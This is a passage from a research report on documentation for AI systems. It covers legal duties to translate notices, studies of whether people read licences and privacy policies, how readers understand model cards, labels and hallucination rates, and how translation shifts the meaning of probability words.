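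A separate set of California rules is better for people who are not fluent in English. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must give consumers a notice before using automated technology to make a significant decision about them, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. The notice must state the specific purpose of using the technology, and "to make decisions about you" is too vague. It must also explain how the technology works and what rights the person has, including any right to opt out. The business must write the notice plainly, without jargon, and provide it in the languages it normally uses for contracts and other information it gives Californian consumers.

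Colorado's AI act of 2024 had almost the same language clause for notices about important decisions. Lawmakers postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, then appear to have replaced it with a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027. The 2024 wording is therefore useful mainly as an example of how to write such a rule.

Under both clauses, a business's duty to translate depends on the languages it already does business in. A bank that advertises and signs contracts in Spanish cannot switch to English when it explains an automated refusal of credit. This is fair, and it costs the bank fairly little because it already has Spanish-speaking staff or translators. But a company that deals with everyone in English has no duty to translate anything, even if a third of its customers read English badly. The rule may also discourage a business from translating its first contract, because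 it would then have to translate its notices too.

Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, a company that asks for consent to use someone's data must let that person choose to read the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the country's constitution. This applies even if the company operates only in English. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025, and these duties begin in May 2027. Like the GDPR, the law covers the handling of data rather than the reliability of an AI system.

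### For and against a duty to translate

The main argument for a legal duty to translate documentation is that companies have little reason to do it voluntarily, because translations, like the better manuals that Duffy and U'Ren discussed, hardly increase sales. Yet a company earns money from people who use its product in Turkish and holds them to terms they may not be able to read.

A company can have one translation of its documentation checked for all users. If it doesn't, users can still translate the document themselves, often with the chatbot it describes, but each of them has to find the English original, realise that it matters and trust a translation that nobody has checked.

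A language rule is also easy to enforce. A regulator can check in minutes whether a Dutch version exists, but may need a comprehension test to judge whether the text is intelligible. But companies and regulators may settle for counting translations, including ones that few people can understand.

The cost depends mostly on which document the law covers. Suppose a checked translation costs 20 euro cents a word, and a company translates from English into the EU's other 23 official languages:

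| Document | Approximate words in English | Cost of 23 translations |
|---|---|---|
| In-product notice | 30 | €138 |
| Plain-language summary of a model | 1,500 | €6,900 |
| System card of 319 pages, at 400 words a page | 127,600 | €587,000 |

The rate is invented, unlike the differences in length. A large developer could easily afford the first two for every model. The third would be a serious expense for a small company, and few ordinary users would read it. Updates add to the cost. Translating all 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy between 2021 and 2025 from scratch, at an average of 2,797 words each, would have cost about €283,000 at this rate. In practice, translators would reuse most of the text from one version to the next.

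Translation also takes time. A company that needs 23 translations must either delay the product's release or publish the English text first and leave other readers with an old version. The Commission faced the same choice with its own guidelines and published in English first.

A broad duty to translate could also lead companies to publish less. Much of a long system card goes beyond what any law requires. If every extra page had to appear in 24 languages, a company could save money by cutting the detailed test results that researchers and journalists rely on. This is a good reason to limit the duty to short texts meant for the public and let technical reports stay in English.

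Machine translation weakens the objection about cost but makes the one about errors more pressing. If each translation has a 2% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake across 23 independent translations is 1 − 0.98^23, or about 37%. A company's lawyers will worry about the 37%, but a reader who uses only one version faces a 2% chance, and the alternative may be a document they cannot read at all.

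The law still has to settle who bears the loss when a translation is wrong. The EU treats all 24 language versions of its laws as equally authentic, and its courts resolve conflicts between them by looking at the law's purpose. In California, a business that negotiates certain consumer contracts mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean must give the customer a translation before the customer signs. The English version determines the parties' rights, but if the translation differs substantially on an important term, the customer can use it to show that there was no contract.

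Letting a chatbot user out of the contract would be only a partial remedy, since it does not help someone who has already followed bad advice because a translated notice left out the word "not". A rule that let users rely on the version they were given would put the risk of translation errors on the company, the only party able to have the translation checked before anyone reads it.

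## Do people read the disclosures they are given?

Few people properly read a document that a company shows them, and hardly anyone reads one they have to look for. The evidence comes mainly from American studies of software licences and privacy policies, so it applies better to some AI documents than to others.

### Licences and sign-up pages

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) followed 45,091 households that had let a research company record every web page they opened. In January 2007, these households visited the sites of 66 companies that sold software or gave it away. Each company posted its licence, the contract that governs use of the software, where shoppers could read it before buying. The researchers left out companies that made customers click "I agree" at checkout, so opening the licence was optional.

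Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers opened a licence on 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers, or 0.05%. The highest share under any definition of a shopper was 0.17%, among people who reached the checkout at some point in the month. Both figures include anyone who stayed on the licence page for at least a second. The median time spent on the retailers' licences was 29 seconds, although an average licence takes eight to ten minutes to read. In a 2014 version of the paper, which covers 90 companies, they again found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence.

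Making a licence easier to find seems to have little effect on how many people read it. Marotta-Wurgler (2012) found this using similar browsing records in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, and also found that those who did read the licence were equally likely to buy the software however one-sided the terms were.

More people open a document when it is part of signing up. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. A "quick join" option let people skip the privacy policy, and 74% took it. Those who read the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes 30 minutes to read. The average for the terms of service was 51 seconds, although they take 16 minutes to read. In both this experiment and the licence study, people who opened a document typically spent about a twentieth of the time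 needed to read it.

The researchers had planted some outrageous clauses, which 98% of participants skipped, according to Fortune (2016). Sovern, writing on a consumer law blog, quotes one that required users to give the company their first-born child. He also notes that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class, who may have had little interest in the network.

But older people behaved much the same in a later experiment. York University (2022) reports that 77.6% of them agreed to NameDrop's privacy policy without opening it, and that 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or a limb. The first figure is better evidence that people don't read disclosures, because some participants may have read the clause about the kidney or limb and assumed that no court would enforce it.

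Placement probably explains much of the large difference between the students and the software shoppers. Shoppers had to go looking for the licence, whereas students saw the policy unless they chose to skip it. People may also be more careful when they know researchers are studying them.

### How much reading would it take?

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor calculated what would happen if Americans read the policy of every website they visited once a year. They took 10 minutes as the time to read a typical policy of about 2,500 words, and estimated that a person visited 1,462 different sites a year. That makes 244 hours, with a range of 181 to 304. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match its own table.)

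Skimming would save less time than one might expect. McDonald and Cranor asked 212 people to search a policy for answers to simple questions. Finding the company's street address alone took about 6.3 minutes, which comes to 154 hours a year across the sites a person visits. The number of sites is the weakest part of both estimates, because the researchers had to extrapolate from a month of browsing data to a year.

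Kang and McCosker (2026), in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, measured the length of 13 platforms' terms, collected between May and December 2025. The shortest, from Mastodon, had 2,055 words, and the longest, from TikTok and Reddit, had about 7,400. Most would take an adult 15 to 30 minutes to read. Together they have about 65,000 words, which would take four and a half hours to read, not counting privacy policies. Kang and McCosker did not study whether people read the terms, but they cite a 2023 survey in which 56% of American adults said they frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them, and another 22% said they sometimes do.

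Nobody can read every disclosure, but reading one may still be reasonable. Someone who uses a single chatbot every day could read a typical AI privacy policy in about 15 minutes. But it is hard to know that this document deserves the time when dozens of others do not.

People seem to have some sense of when to read a disclosure. Bakos and colleagues found that visitors opened the licences of free software almost three times as often as those of paid software, and that smaller companies' licences got more attention than larger companies'. Trusting a familiar company saves time, but if people treat AI the same way, the best-known developers' documents will get the least scrutiny per user. Older and richer shoppers were also more likely to open a licence, so documentation may be less likely to reach the people who have the most trouble getting information elsewhere.

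### The case against mandated disclosure

Mandated disclosure is information that a law requires a company to give to consumers or the public. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that it fails as a method, however well lawmakers design it. They found several hundred such requirements in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They accept that information can help people decide, but they object to the standard text that a law orders a company to hand over, which works only if the reader finds, understands, remembers and uses it.

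They argue mainly that people are given too many disclosures. They imagine a man called Chris Consumer who reads every disclosure he comes across in a day, including the warning on his toaster, the terms of two news sites, a towing company's form and the risks of a flu shot. He falls asleep reading the papers for refinancing his house. Each text might have helped someone with nothing else to do, but reading them all takes up his day and improves none of his decisions.

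This is a strong argument against adding another AI document, but it is much weaker against replacing several documents with a single short one, because people would then have less to read.

The argument about skill is more mixed. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study that gave three simple questions about chance and percentages to women of above-average literacy. Thirty percent got none right and only 16% got all three. Many of these women would get little use from a table of error rates. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that simplification fails, citing a guide for prostate cancer patients that was still at a seventh-grade level, which they say would exclude about half the population. But that level is a readability score, which doesn't measure whether patients understood the guide.

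They also argue that explaining complex matters takes either technical terms or many ordinary words. This is convincing for a mortgage, and probably for a full account of how an AI model behaves, but less convincing for a single failure mode. A user doesn't need to understand language models to follow the advice "check any legal case the model cites, because the model may have invented it".

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure can do harm. A court may refuse to enforce an oppressive term because the company hid it, but a company that has made the required disclosure can reply that it hid nothing. An AI developer might similarly use a warning that its chatbot makes mistakes, even if hardly any users had noticed it.

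Disclosure can also make honest organizations look worse. The Clery Act requires about 6,600 American colleges and similar institutions to publish crime statistics. A college that encourages students to report crimes will record more of them and so look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Similarly, an AI developer that searches hard for failures and publishes them can look worse than a rival that barely tests its model. Standard tests would help because readers could compare the same measurements.

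Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Bubb (2015) accepts much of the criticism in his review of the book, *TMI?*, but rejects the conclusion and would have regulators test which disclosures work. This seems right, because a long record of failures is a reason to demand evidence for a new disclosure, but it can't show that a very different kind would fail.

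### Short notices at the point of choice

The most promising alternative is a notice so short that people take it in without deciding to read. Bubb cites a study which found that calorie counts on menus cut the average calories per purchase at Starbucks by 6%. Customers' knowledge of calorie counts did not improve significantly, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when asked what mattered in their choice. The counts may therefore have worked mainly as a reminder.

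Restaurant hygiene grades used to be the best-known success of this kind. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades in 1998, and restaurants began displaying them to customers. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined that result with more data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway as it ended. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

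The re-analysis removes the main evidence that the grades kept people out of hospital. It does not settle whether diners notice the letters, and a letter on a door is easier to take in than an inspection report.

A single grade would also suit a chatbot less well than a restaurant. Everyone who eats at a restaurant depends on the same kitchen, whereas a chatbot may be good at summarizing letters and bad at tax questions, or more reliable in English than in Turkish. Ben-Shahar and Schneider make a similar objection to the annual percentage rate, which works well for comparing similar loans but not for choosing a type of loan. Grades for particular tasks and languages would be more informative, though each extra grade would make the notice longer.

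Another drawback of reminders is that they push everyone in the same direction. Bubb discusses graphic pictures on cigarette packs, which tend to make people think smoking is riskier. He calculated from survey data that 41.5% of smokers underestimated the risk of dying from a smoking-related illness. Raising everyone's estimate would make these smokers more accurate and the other 58.5% less so. That may be acceptable when the aim is to stop people smoking. It may be less so when the aim is calibrated reliance on AI, because a general warning could make an overly trusting user more careful but lead a sceptical one to reject even more good answers.

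### Can a few readers protect everyone else?

Some economists argue that most people don't need to read disclosures, because a minority of careful customers will force companies to treat everyone well. Bakos and colleagues worked out how large this "informed minority" would have to be.

Suppose 1,000 people are ready to pay €100 for a program that costs almost nothing to copy. Good terms, including a year of free support, would cost the seller €20 per customer. If the seller offers good terms, all 1,000 people buy and it keeps €80,000. If it offers bad terms, it keeps €100 from each customer but loses everyone who reads them. Bad terms are more profitable unless at least 200 people read them. The researchers based the 20% cost on the prices that companies charged for support. They had found only one or two readers in 1,000.

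Better documentation can be much cheaper than better terms. At the invented rate used earlier, 23 translations of a plain-language summary cost €6,900, which a company would recover by keeping 29 customers who each pay €240 a year. A tiny minority of customers could therefore be enough if they would cancel over a missing translation. Marotta-Wurgler's results are discouraging, though, because even the people who read a licence bought the software regardless of its terms.

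Companies can also offer benefits that only careful readers get. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mention a Comcast cable contract that let customers opt out of an arbitration clause only if they notified the company. AI services can do something similar with personal data. Pandit and colleagues found that using people's data for training by default is a common problem with these services. If a company lets users turn this off, those who find the setting and use it protect only their own conversations.

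Even if careful readers of English forced a company to improve its documents, they would be unlikely to notice that the Vietnamese version was out of date, or that the assistant made more mistakes in Vietnamese. Careful readers of Vietnamese would have to notice these problems, and there might be too few of them to affect the company's profits.

Journalists, researchers and consumer groups are more promising readers because each can inform thousands of people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that mandates help these groups much, arguing that they can get the information anyway, often rely on their own tests and do not necessarily explain things more clearly than the original. Their argument partly applies to AI, because anyone can test a public chatbot. But outsiders can't examine a developer's own tests unless the developer publishes them, so a system card that users never open can still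 be worth publishing.

Software could also read disclosures for users. McDonald and Cranor describe a standard called P3P, which let a browser check a website's privacy policy against the user's preferences. Popular browsers supported it, but most users remained unfamiliar with it. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (Adhikari, Das and Dewri, 2025) reviews 109 papers, mostly on privacy policies and software for analysing them. Twenty-two dealt with sorting the text into categories, four with answering questions about it and only one with summarizing it. Today's chatbots can answer questions about a policy and summarize it in many languages, but users still have to think to ask.

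### How far this applies to AI documents

How people come across a document matters at least as much as its subject, so each type of AI document has a different closest comparison:

| AI document | How people come across it | Closest evidence | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card or model card | They look for it | Bakos and colleagues: at most about two in 1,000 shoppers opened a licence | Specialists read it and may pass on the findings |
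| Terms of use | At sign-up | Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch: 74% skipped a privacy policy | People may rely on the service every day |
| In-product notice | On screen while they work | Bubb: calorie counts changed what people bought, but many smokers ignored written warnings | The same line appears beside right and wrong answers |
| Notice of a decision | In a message about their own case | None of these studies | The outcome affects them directly |

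The in-product notice is the hardest to judge. Users don't have to look for it, which avoids the biggest problem with system cards. But smokers also saw the written warning every time they picked up a pack, and many ignored it. Adhikari and colleagues point out that privacy policy notices often arrive at a bad moment, so people dismiss them immediately. A permanent line under a chat window doesn't interrupt anyone, which probably makes it less annoying but easier to overlook.

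None of these studies measured how often people open an AI system card or notice a warning in a chatbot, so they provide no figure for 2025 or 2026. Even Pandit and colleagues relied on older research to support the claim that consumers don't read such documents. Developers could answer part of the question by publishing web traffic data on how many users open each document and in which language. To learn whether users notice a warning in a chatbot, developers would have to ask them or track their eye movements.

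## Which facts about an AI system can ordinary readers understand?

Ordinary readers can probably understand what an AI system is for, what data it uses and a specific warning about its mistakes, if the text is short and concrete. They are much more likely to misread error rates and test scores. The evidence comes from a handful of studies, most of which measured whether people liked a document or could use it for a task. Few checked whether readers understood it correctly, and none compared versions in different languages.

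### A one-page card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, by researchers mainly from Nokia Bell Labs. They designed a one-page summary of an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks and data. The card pairs each risk with the steps taken to reduce it, gives the accuracy of each model in the system, and explains how to report a problem.

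The researchers compared the card with a longer report on the same topics. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts (who check that a company follows the rules) and 105 ordinary US residents who roughly matched the census in age, sex and race. Each person used the card for one system and the report for another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognizes customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. The ordinary residents then wrote an email to the organization using the system, giving their reasons for either thanking it or asking it to remove the system.

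Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. They gave a 1 to a vague email that could have been about any AI system. A 5 required a clear recommendation and a range of arguments specific to the system.

| | Ordinary residents | Developers | Compliance experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with the card (out of 5) | 2.92 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
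| Email quality with the report | 1.91 | 2.17 | 2.31 |
| Usability of the card (out of 100) | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Usability of the report | 49 | 59 | 58 |
| Average time with the card | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Average time with the report | 6 min 34 s | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s |
| Preferred the card | 70% | 58% | 58% |

A better document can apparently make up for a good deal of missing expertise. Ordinary residents who used the card wrote better emails than compliance experts who used the report. They also gave an average of 2.34 arguments with the card and 1.57 with the report. How much people said they knew about AI made no significant difference to the quality of their emails.

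But an email can score well even if its writer has misunderstood something. The raters looked for risks and mitigations, among other things. These are headings on the card, so a participant could score well by going through it section by section. Somebody can also copy an accuracy figure into an email without knowing what it measures. The researchers did not ask participants to find a particular fact or explain it in their own words, as a comprehension test would.

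The sample is a bigger problem for the question of language. The researchers recruited only US residents because they wanted native English speakers, who would have no trouble with the study materials. That was reasonable for comparing two layouts, but the experiment provides no evidence about people who read English badly. An early version of the card scored grade 11 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, so such readers might struggle with it even though it is short. The team dropped icons and avoided using several shades of red for the sake of readers from other cultures, but it did not test the card with them.

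Bogucka and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Vanessa Bracamonte and three co-authors showed longer and shorter model cards to non-experts. People found the longer cards less understandable, but the short card slightly lowered their trust in the AI system. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since users may have trusted the system too much to begin with. It would be more worrying if a long card reassured people because it looked thorough, even though they understood less of it.

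Some participants in the Nokia study felt similarly about the short card. One developer called it "a little simple" and suspected something was missing. Readers who want to check can scan a code on the card to open the full report.

### Can readers tell what a model does?

Crisan and colleagues came closer to testing comprehension in their study of interactive model cards. They showed 20 analysts the standard card for a program that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Almost half could not work out what the program did, which should be the easiest fact on the card. Four thought it sorted texts in some more general way, and one mistook the program's training data for the model itself. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure of their answers.

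The standard documentation made the task harder than necessary because it split the description of the program between two cards, one for an existing model and one for the version developers had adapted from it. The analysts had to work out from names such as "DistilBERT" and "SST-2" which text applied to which model.

The interactive version began with a short summary that highlighted the program's task, and it hid technical details until the reader clicked to see them. It showed a warning when a result came from too few examples. Readers could type in a sentence, see how the program classified it and record whether they agreed. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found this version easier to read and understand, and the researchers report that it helped people describe the program accurately.

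Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because every analyst saw the standard card first and then got a demonstration of the interactive one. Much of the new design also doesn't require interactivity. A developer could add a plain summary and a few warnings to an ordinary card in an afternoon.

Fifteen analysts said that adding their own examples helped them. This could be especially useful to people who can't read the documentation, because a Turkish speaker can type a Turkish sentence and judge the result without knowing English. But a few examples are a poor guide to how often a model fails. If it gets one sentence in five wrong, someone who tries five sentences has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no mistakes.

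The analysts had more trouble with the parts of the card about risk. One agreed that unintended uses were important but asked how to tell which uses were unintended. Another read "bias" as a technical fault in the model's training, unrelated to discrimination. Crisan and colleagues concluded that the material on unintended uses, ethics and safety was too ambiguous for people to act on.

### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

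Some researchers have tried reducing documentation to a label like the energy rating on a washing machine. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed two such labels to 16 people, most of whom worked with AI. Each label gave an image recognition model an overall rating and colour-coded icons for properties such as accuracy, energy use and robustness. Participants also saw a research paper, a model card, a blog article and other documents about one of the models.

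Participants liked how quickly they could take in the label, and one said none of the other documents was as easy to understand. Yet participants often misunderstood it. "Robustness" meant how well a model performs on images deliberately altered to cause errors, but one participant thought it meant that the model "hallucinates very little". Another could not really imagine what the measures meant. Participants were also confused about how the overall rating combined the separate results, and one asked what green meant for him.

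The colours showed how a model compared with others, so a green icon did not mean that the model was good enough for a particular job. Several participants did not notice that the icons were coloured until they saw the second label. Bogucka and colleagues mention that people often cannot tell whether orange or yellow signals the greater risk.

Only one of the 16 participants was a beginner in AI, and none was a complete novice, so the general public would probably find the labels harder to understand. Readers may wrongly think they understand familiar words like "robustness" or "accuracy", whereas they would know that they don't understand "pinned AUC". That is a reason to be cautious about the usability ratings in the other studies.

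### What does a 59% hallucination rate mean?

Error rates cause similar trouble. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by a firm that tests AI models, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%. Many readers would probably conclude that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. When a headline gives a percentage without specifying the total, people are likely to assume the most natural one, which here is all the model's answers.

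That is not how the firm calculates it. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the test, is:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The calculation leaves out every question the model answered correctly. The result is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. To work out the share of all questions it answered wrongly, a reader also needs the model's accuracy, which is the share of all questions it answered correctly.

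The article gives no figure for accuracy, but it ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2. Shortly before GPT-6.2 came out, the three highest accuracy scores on the test were between 66% and 68%. Assuming that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70%, the results for 100 questions would be:

- 70 right answers
- about 18 wrong answers, which is 59% of the remaining 30
- about 12 questions that the model answered only partly or not at all

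So about 18 questions in 100 got a wrong answer, less than a third as many as the headline figure suggests. This estimate doesn't depend much on the assumed accuracy. At 65% accuracy, about 21 answers would be wrong, and at 75%, about 15.

Someone looking at an answer on their screen may want a third figure, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Excluding the 12 questions without a full answer, the model gave 88 answers, of which 18, or about 20%, were wrong. The same results can therefore produce a figure of 59%, 18% or 20%, all correct.

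Counts also make it easier to compare models. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores questions that the model declines. A little arithmetic with this score gives approximate counts for two other models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |
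| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% (calculated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70 (assumed) | 18 | 12 | 59% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. A user who can check the answers might prefer Claude, while one who can't would probably be better off with Gemini. Users can't make that choice from the hallucination rate alone, which leaves out the right answers, or from accuracy alone, which counts a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

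"Hallucination rate" can mean very different things. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, first gave a rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate at 51%. These figures can't be measuring the same thing, but a reader who sees only one has no reason to suspect that.

Some evidence suggests that counts would help. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people who are weak with numbers understand risks better when they read "3 out of 10" instead of "30%". They also cite an experiment on the table that engineers use to show a model's right and wrong predictions. Non-experts understood the table much better after researchers put its terms in context and added a chart showing the order in which to read it. Neither finding is about hallucination rates, so it is an inference that "18 wrong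 answers out of 100" would be clearer to chatbot users.

Even this version would have to specify "out of 100 difficult factual questions", because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy for AI models, and a user who asks simpler things should see fewer mistakes. It also wouldn't help users tell which 18 answers were wrong. Results for separate subjects would help a little more, and Artificial Analysis breaks down its scores by field, including health and law. But it colours the scores relative to other models, so a model with a green score for law did better than its rivals but may still give unreliable legal answers.

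### Asking an assistant to explain the document

A chatbot could in principle explain any document in the user's own language and at the right level of detail. The best evidence on how well this works comes from privacy policies. In *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025), Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann tested a browser extension that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assess the privacy policy of each website the user visited. The extension showed a green, yellow or red face, listed the main concerns and answered questions in a chat.

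The 22 participants lived in two German cities and ranged from novices to a data protection officer. All said they rarely or never read privacy policies. They used the extension to explore the policies of a news site and PayPal, to choose between four online bookshops with identical prices, and to look at websites they picked themselves.

All the participants said that the simpler language improved their understanding, and one called the tool a "translator". *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2026), a fuller account of the study, reports an average usability score of 88.9 out of 100, compared with a typical score of 68 to 70 for other products. Ordinary residents in the Nokia study gave the impact assessment card 63, though the people and tasks were too different for a strict comparison.

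The extension also suggested questions, which partly solves the problem of users not knowing what to ask. Participants who knew little about privacy relied heavily on these suggestions, and some participants asked almost nothing else.

However, the researchers measured only how well participants felt they understood the policies. They didn't test participants on the contents or compare them with a group that read the policies unaided. They cite an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, which found that a similar assistant improved comprehension.

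The researchers checked all 368 of the chatbot's answers and found problems in 60 (16%). They then built a second version that searched the policy for relevant passages and was supposed to decline to answer if it didn't find enough. They asked this version 339 of the original questions, and it answered 196.

| Problem | First version (368 answers) | Second version (196 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete because the software had captured only part of the policy | 13 | 0 |
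| Left out relevant information | 12 | 5 |
| Repeated the company's reassuring language | 12 | 0 |
| Too general to be useful | 8 | 2 |
| Invented information | 5 | 0 |
| Lacked links or instructions that were on the web page | 4 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 4 | 0 |
| Seemed to contradict itself | 2 | 2 |
| Drew a wrong conclusion from the right passage | 0 | 1 |

Users can easily notice when a chatbot has misunderstood a question and ask again. Invented or missing information is more dangerous because users would have to read the policy to discover it. One answer, for instance, stated that outside auditors check PayPal's compliance with certain privacy rules, although the policy did not specify this. Another recommended a service with weaker privacy protection.

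The second version was more accurate largely because it declined 143 questions. Freiberger and colleagues judged 45 of these refusals correct because the policy did not contain the answer, and another 42 acceptable because the policy was vague. In 13 cases, the software had captured only part of the policy. In the remaining 43, the chatbot missed a relevant passage or the question required considering the whole policy. For example, it declined to answer a question about security although the policy mentioned firewalls, encryption and access controls.

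The second version gave a correct and faithful answer to 185 of 339 questions, or 55%. The researchers tested it only on recorded questions, so they don't know how people would react to so many refusals. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may well make fewer mistakes and refuse less often.

This approach is promising for people who don't read English, and participants appreciated that the chat could handle several languages. But the researchers did not compare the quality of the answers between languages. Six participants asked for links to the relevant passages of the policy, which would be a sensible way to let users check the answers. But a link to an English passage is little help to someone who asked in Vietnamese because they can't read English.

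### Do assistants describe their own limits correctly?

There is hardly any direct evidence on this. In the privacy study, GPT-4o invented some information about its own assessment of the policy, so a chatbot can misdescribe even work it has just done. But there were only five invented answers in total, and the researchers don't say how many were about the assessment.

The hallucination rate is indirect evidence of how well a model can describe its own weaknesses. A model that gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 59% of the questions it can't get right often fails to detect, or at least to report, that it lacks a particular fact. It probably can't reliably list the subjects on which it makes the most mistakes either. But these are different abilities, and a model might describe its weaknesses well in general while failing to detect them in a particular answer.

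A developer can make the task easier by giving the assistant its own system card to read. The assistant then explains a document, as in the privacy study, instead of relying on its training, which probably included little or nothing about its own final test results. It could still make the same errors. Repeating reassuring language would be particularly awkward here, because the company that wrote the document also built the assistant.

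### From purpose to rare risks

Some facts about an AI system are much easier to convey than others. This table separates what researchers have tested from what seems likely:

| Fact | Evidence from readers | Inference for ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Crisan and colleagues: almost half of analysts could not identify it on a standard card, and a clearer card helped | Easy if the first sentence names the task |
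| Data use | Freiberger and colleagues: people felt that they understood simpler explanations, but took no test | Fairly easy if the text names familiar things |
| Named failure modes | No direct test, but Crisan and colleagues found that people could not act on abstract warnings | Fairly easy with an example and something to do |
| Error rates | Research on other risks favours counts over percentages | Possible as a count out of a clearly stated total |
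| Test scores | Fischer and colleagues: even people who worked with AI misread them | Hard without an explanation of what the test measures |
| Rare, severe risks | None in these studies | Probably the hardest |

Small changes in wording can make the easier facts clearer. While designing their card, Bogucka and colleagues replaced "facial data" with "facial images", so a shopper would know what the camera records. Advice to check any legal case the model cites is also clearer than a warning that the model "may produce inaccurate citations", because the reader doesn't have to work out what to do.

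Rare risks are hard for readers to judge because the same rate can seem negligible or alarming. Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations. Someone who has ten conversations a day would have about a 1 in 28 chance of getting such an answer within a year. If a million people used the chatbot that much, it would give about 100 such answers a day. A regulator needs the daily total. A user may not learn much from either figure, and a description of the harmful answer and what to do if they see one would probably help them more.

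Developers could settle many of these uncertainties with the kind of user testing already common for medicine leaflets. To test whether people understood a notice about error rates, developers could ask them how many wrong answers they would expect from ten difficult questions. To test whether people can use that number, developers could show them several of the chatbot's answers and ask which they would check first. Testing only native English speakers would again leave out the readers who most need a version in another language.

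## What changes when a warning or limitation is translated?

Even a word-for-word translation can misinform. Words for likelihood may become stronger or weaker, a technical term may have no everyday equivalent in the new language, and plain sentences may become formal. The best evidence comes from climate reports and medicine leaflets, which scientists and drug companies have published in many languages for decades.

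### How likely is "likely"?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines its likelihood words in a table in each report. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues tested whether the public understands the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC intends. They collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, from countries including Brazil, China, Japan, Poland and Turkey, as Budescu recounts in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one expressed. In every sample, their numbers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most people took "very likely" to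 mean about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

The experiment also tested whether it helps to put the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". One group read sentences in this form, while the other had the IPCC's table to consult. Putting the numbers in the sentence raised the share of answers within the IPCC's range from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from about 19% to 37% for "very likely". It also made answers in different languages more alike, which is the most useful result for translators. But nearly two thirds of the people who read "greater than 90%" still gave an estimate outside that range. Some may have been giving their own opinion about the climate instead of interpreting the sentence.

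Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, looked more closely at two languages. They asked 110 students in London and 84 in the Chinese city of Jinan what number each IPCC phrase suggested, then repeated the study with 185 visitors to parks in the same cities. The Chinese readings of the stronger phrases were far too low:

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, Chinese students | Median reading, Chinese park visitors |
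|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 50% | 50% |

The Chinese students also disagreed more among themselves. The middle half of their estimates for a phrase covered 26 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the British students. In the parks, however, the British varied more on the low-probability phrases. The researchers overheard one woman say she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive.

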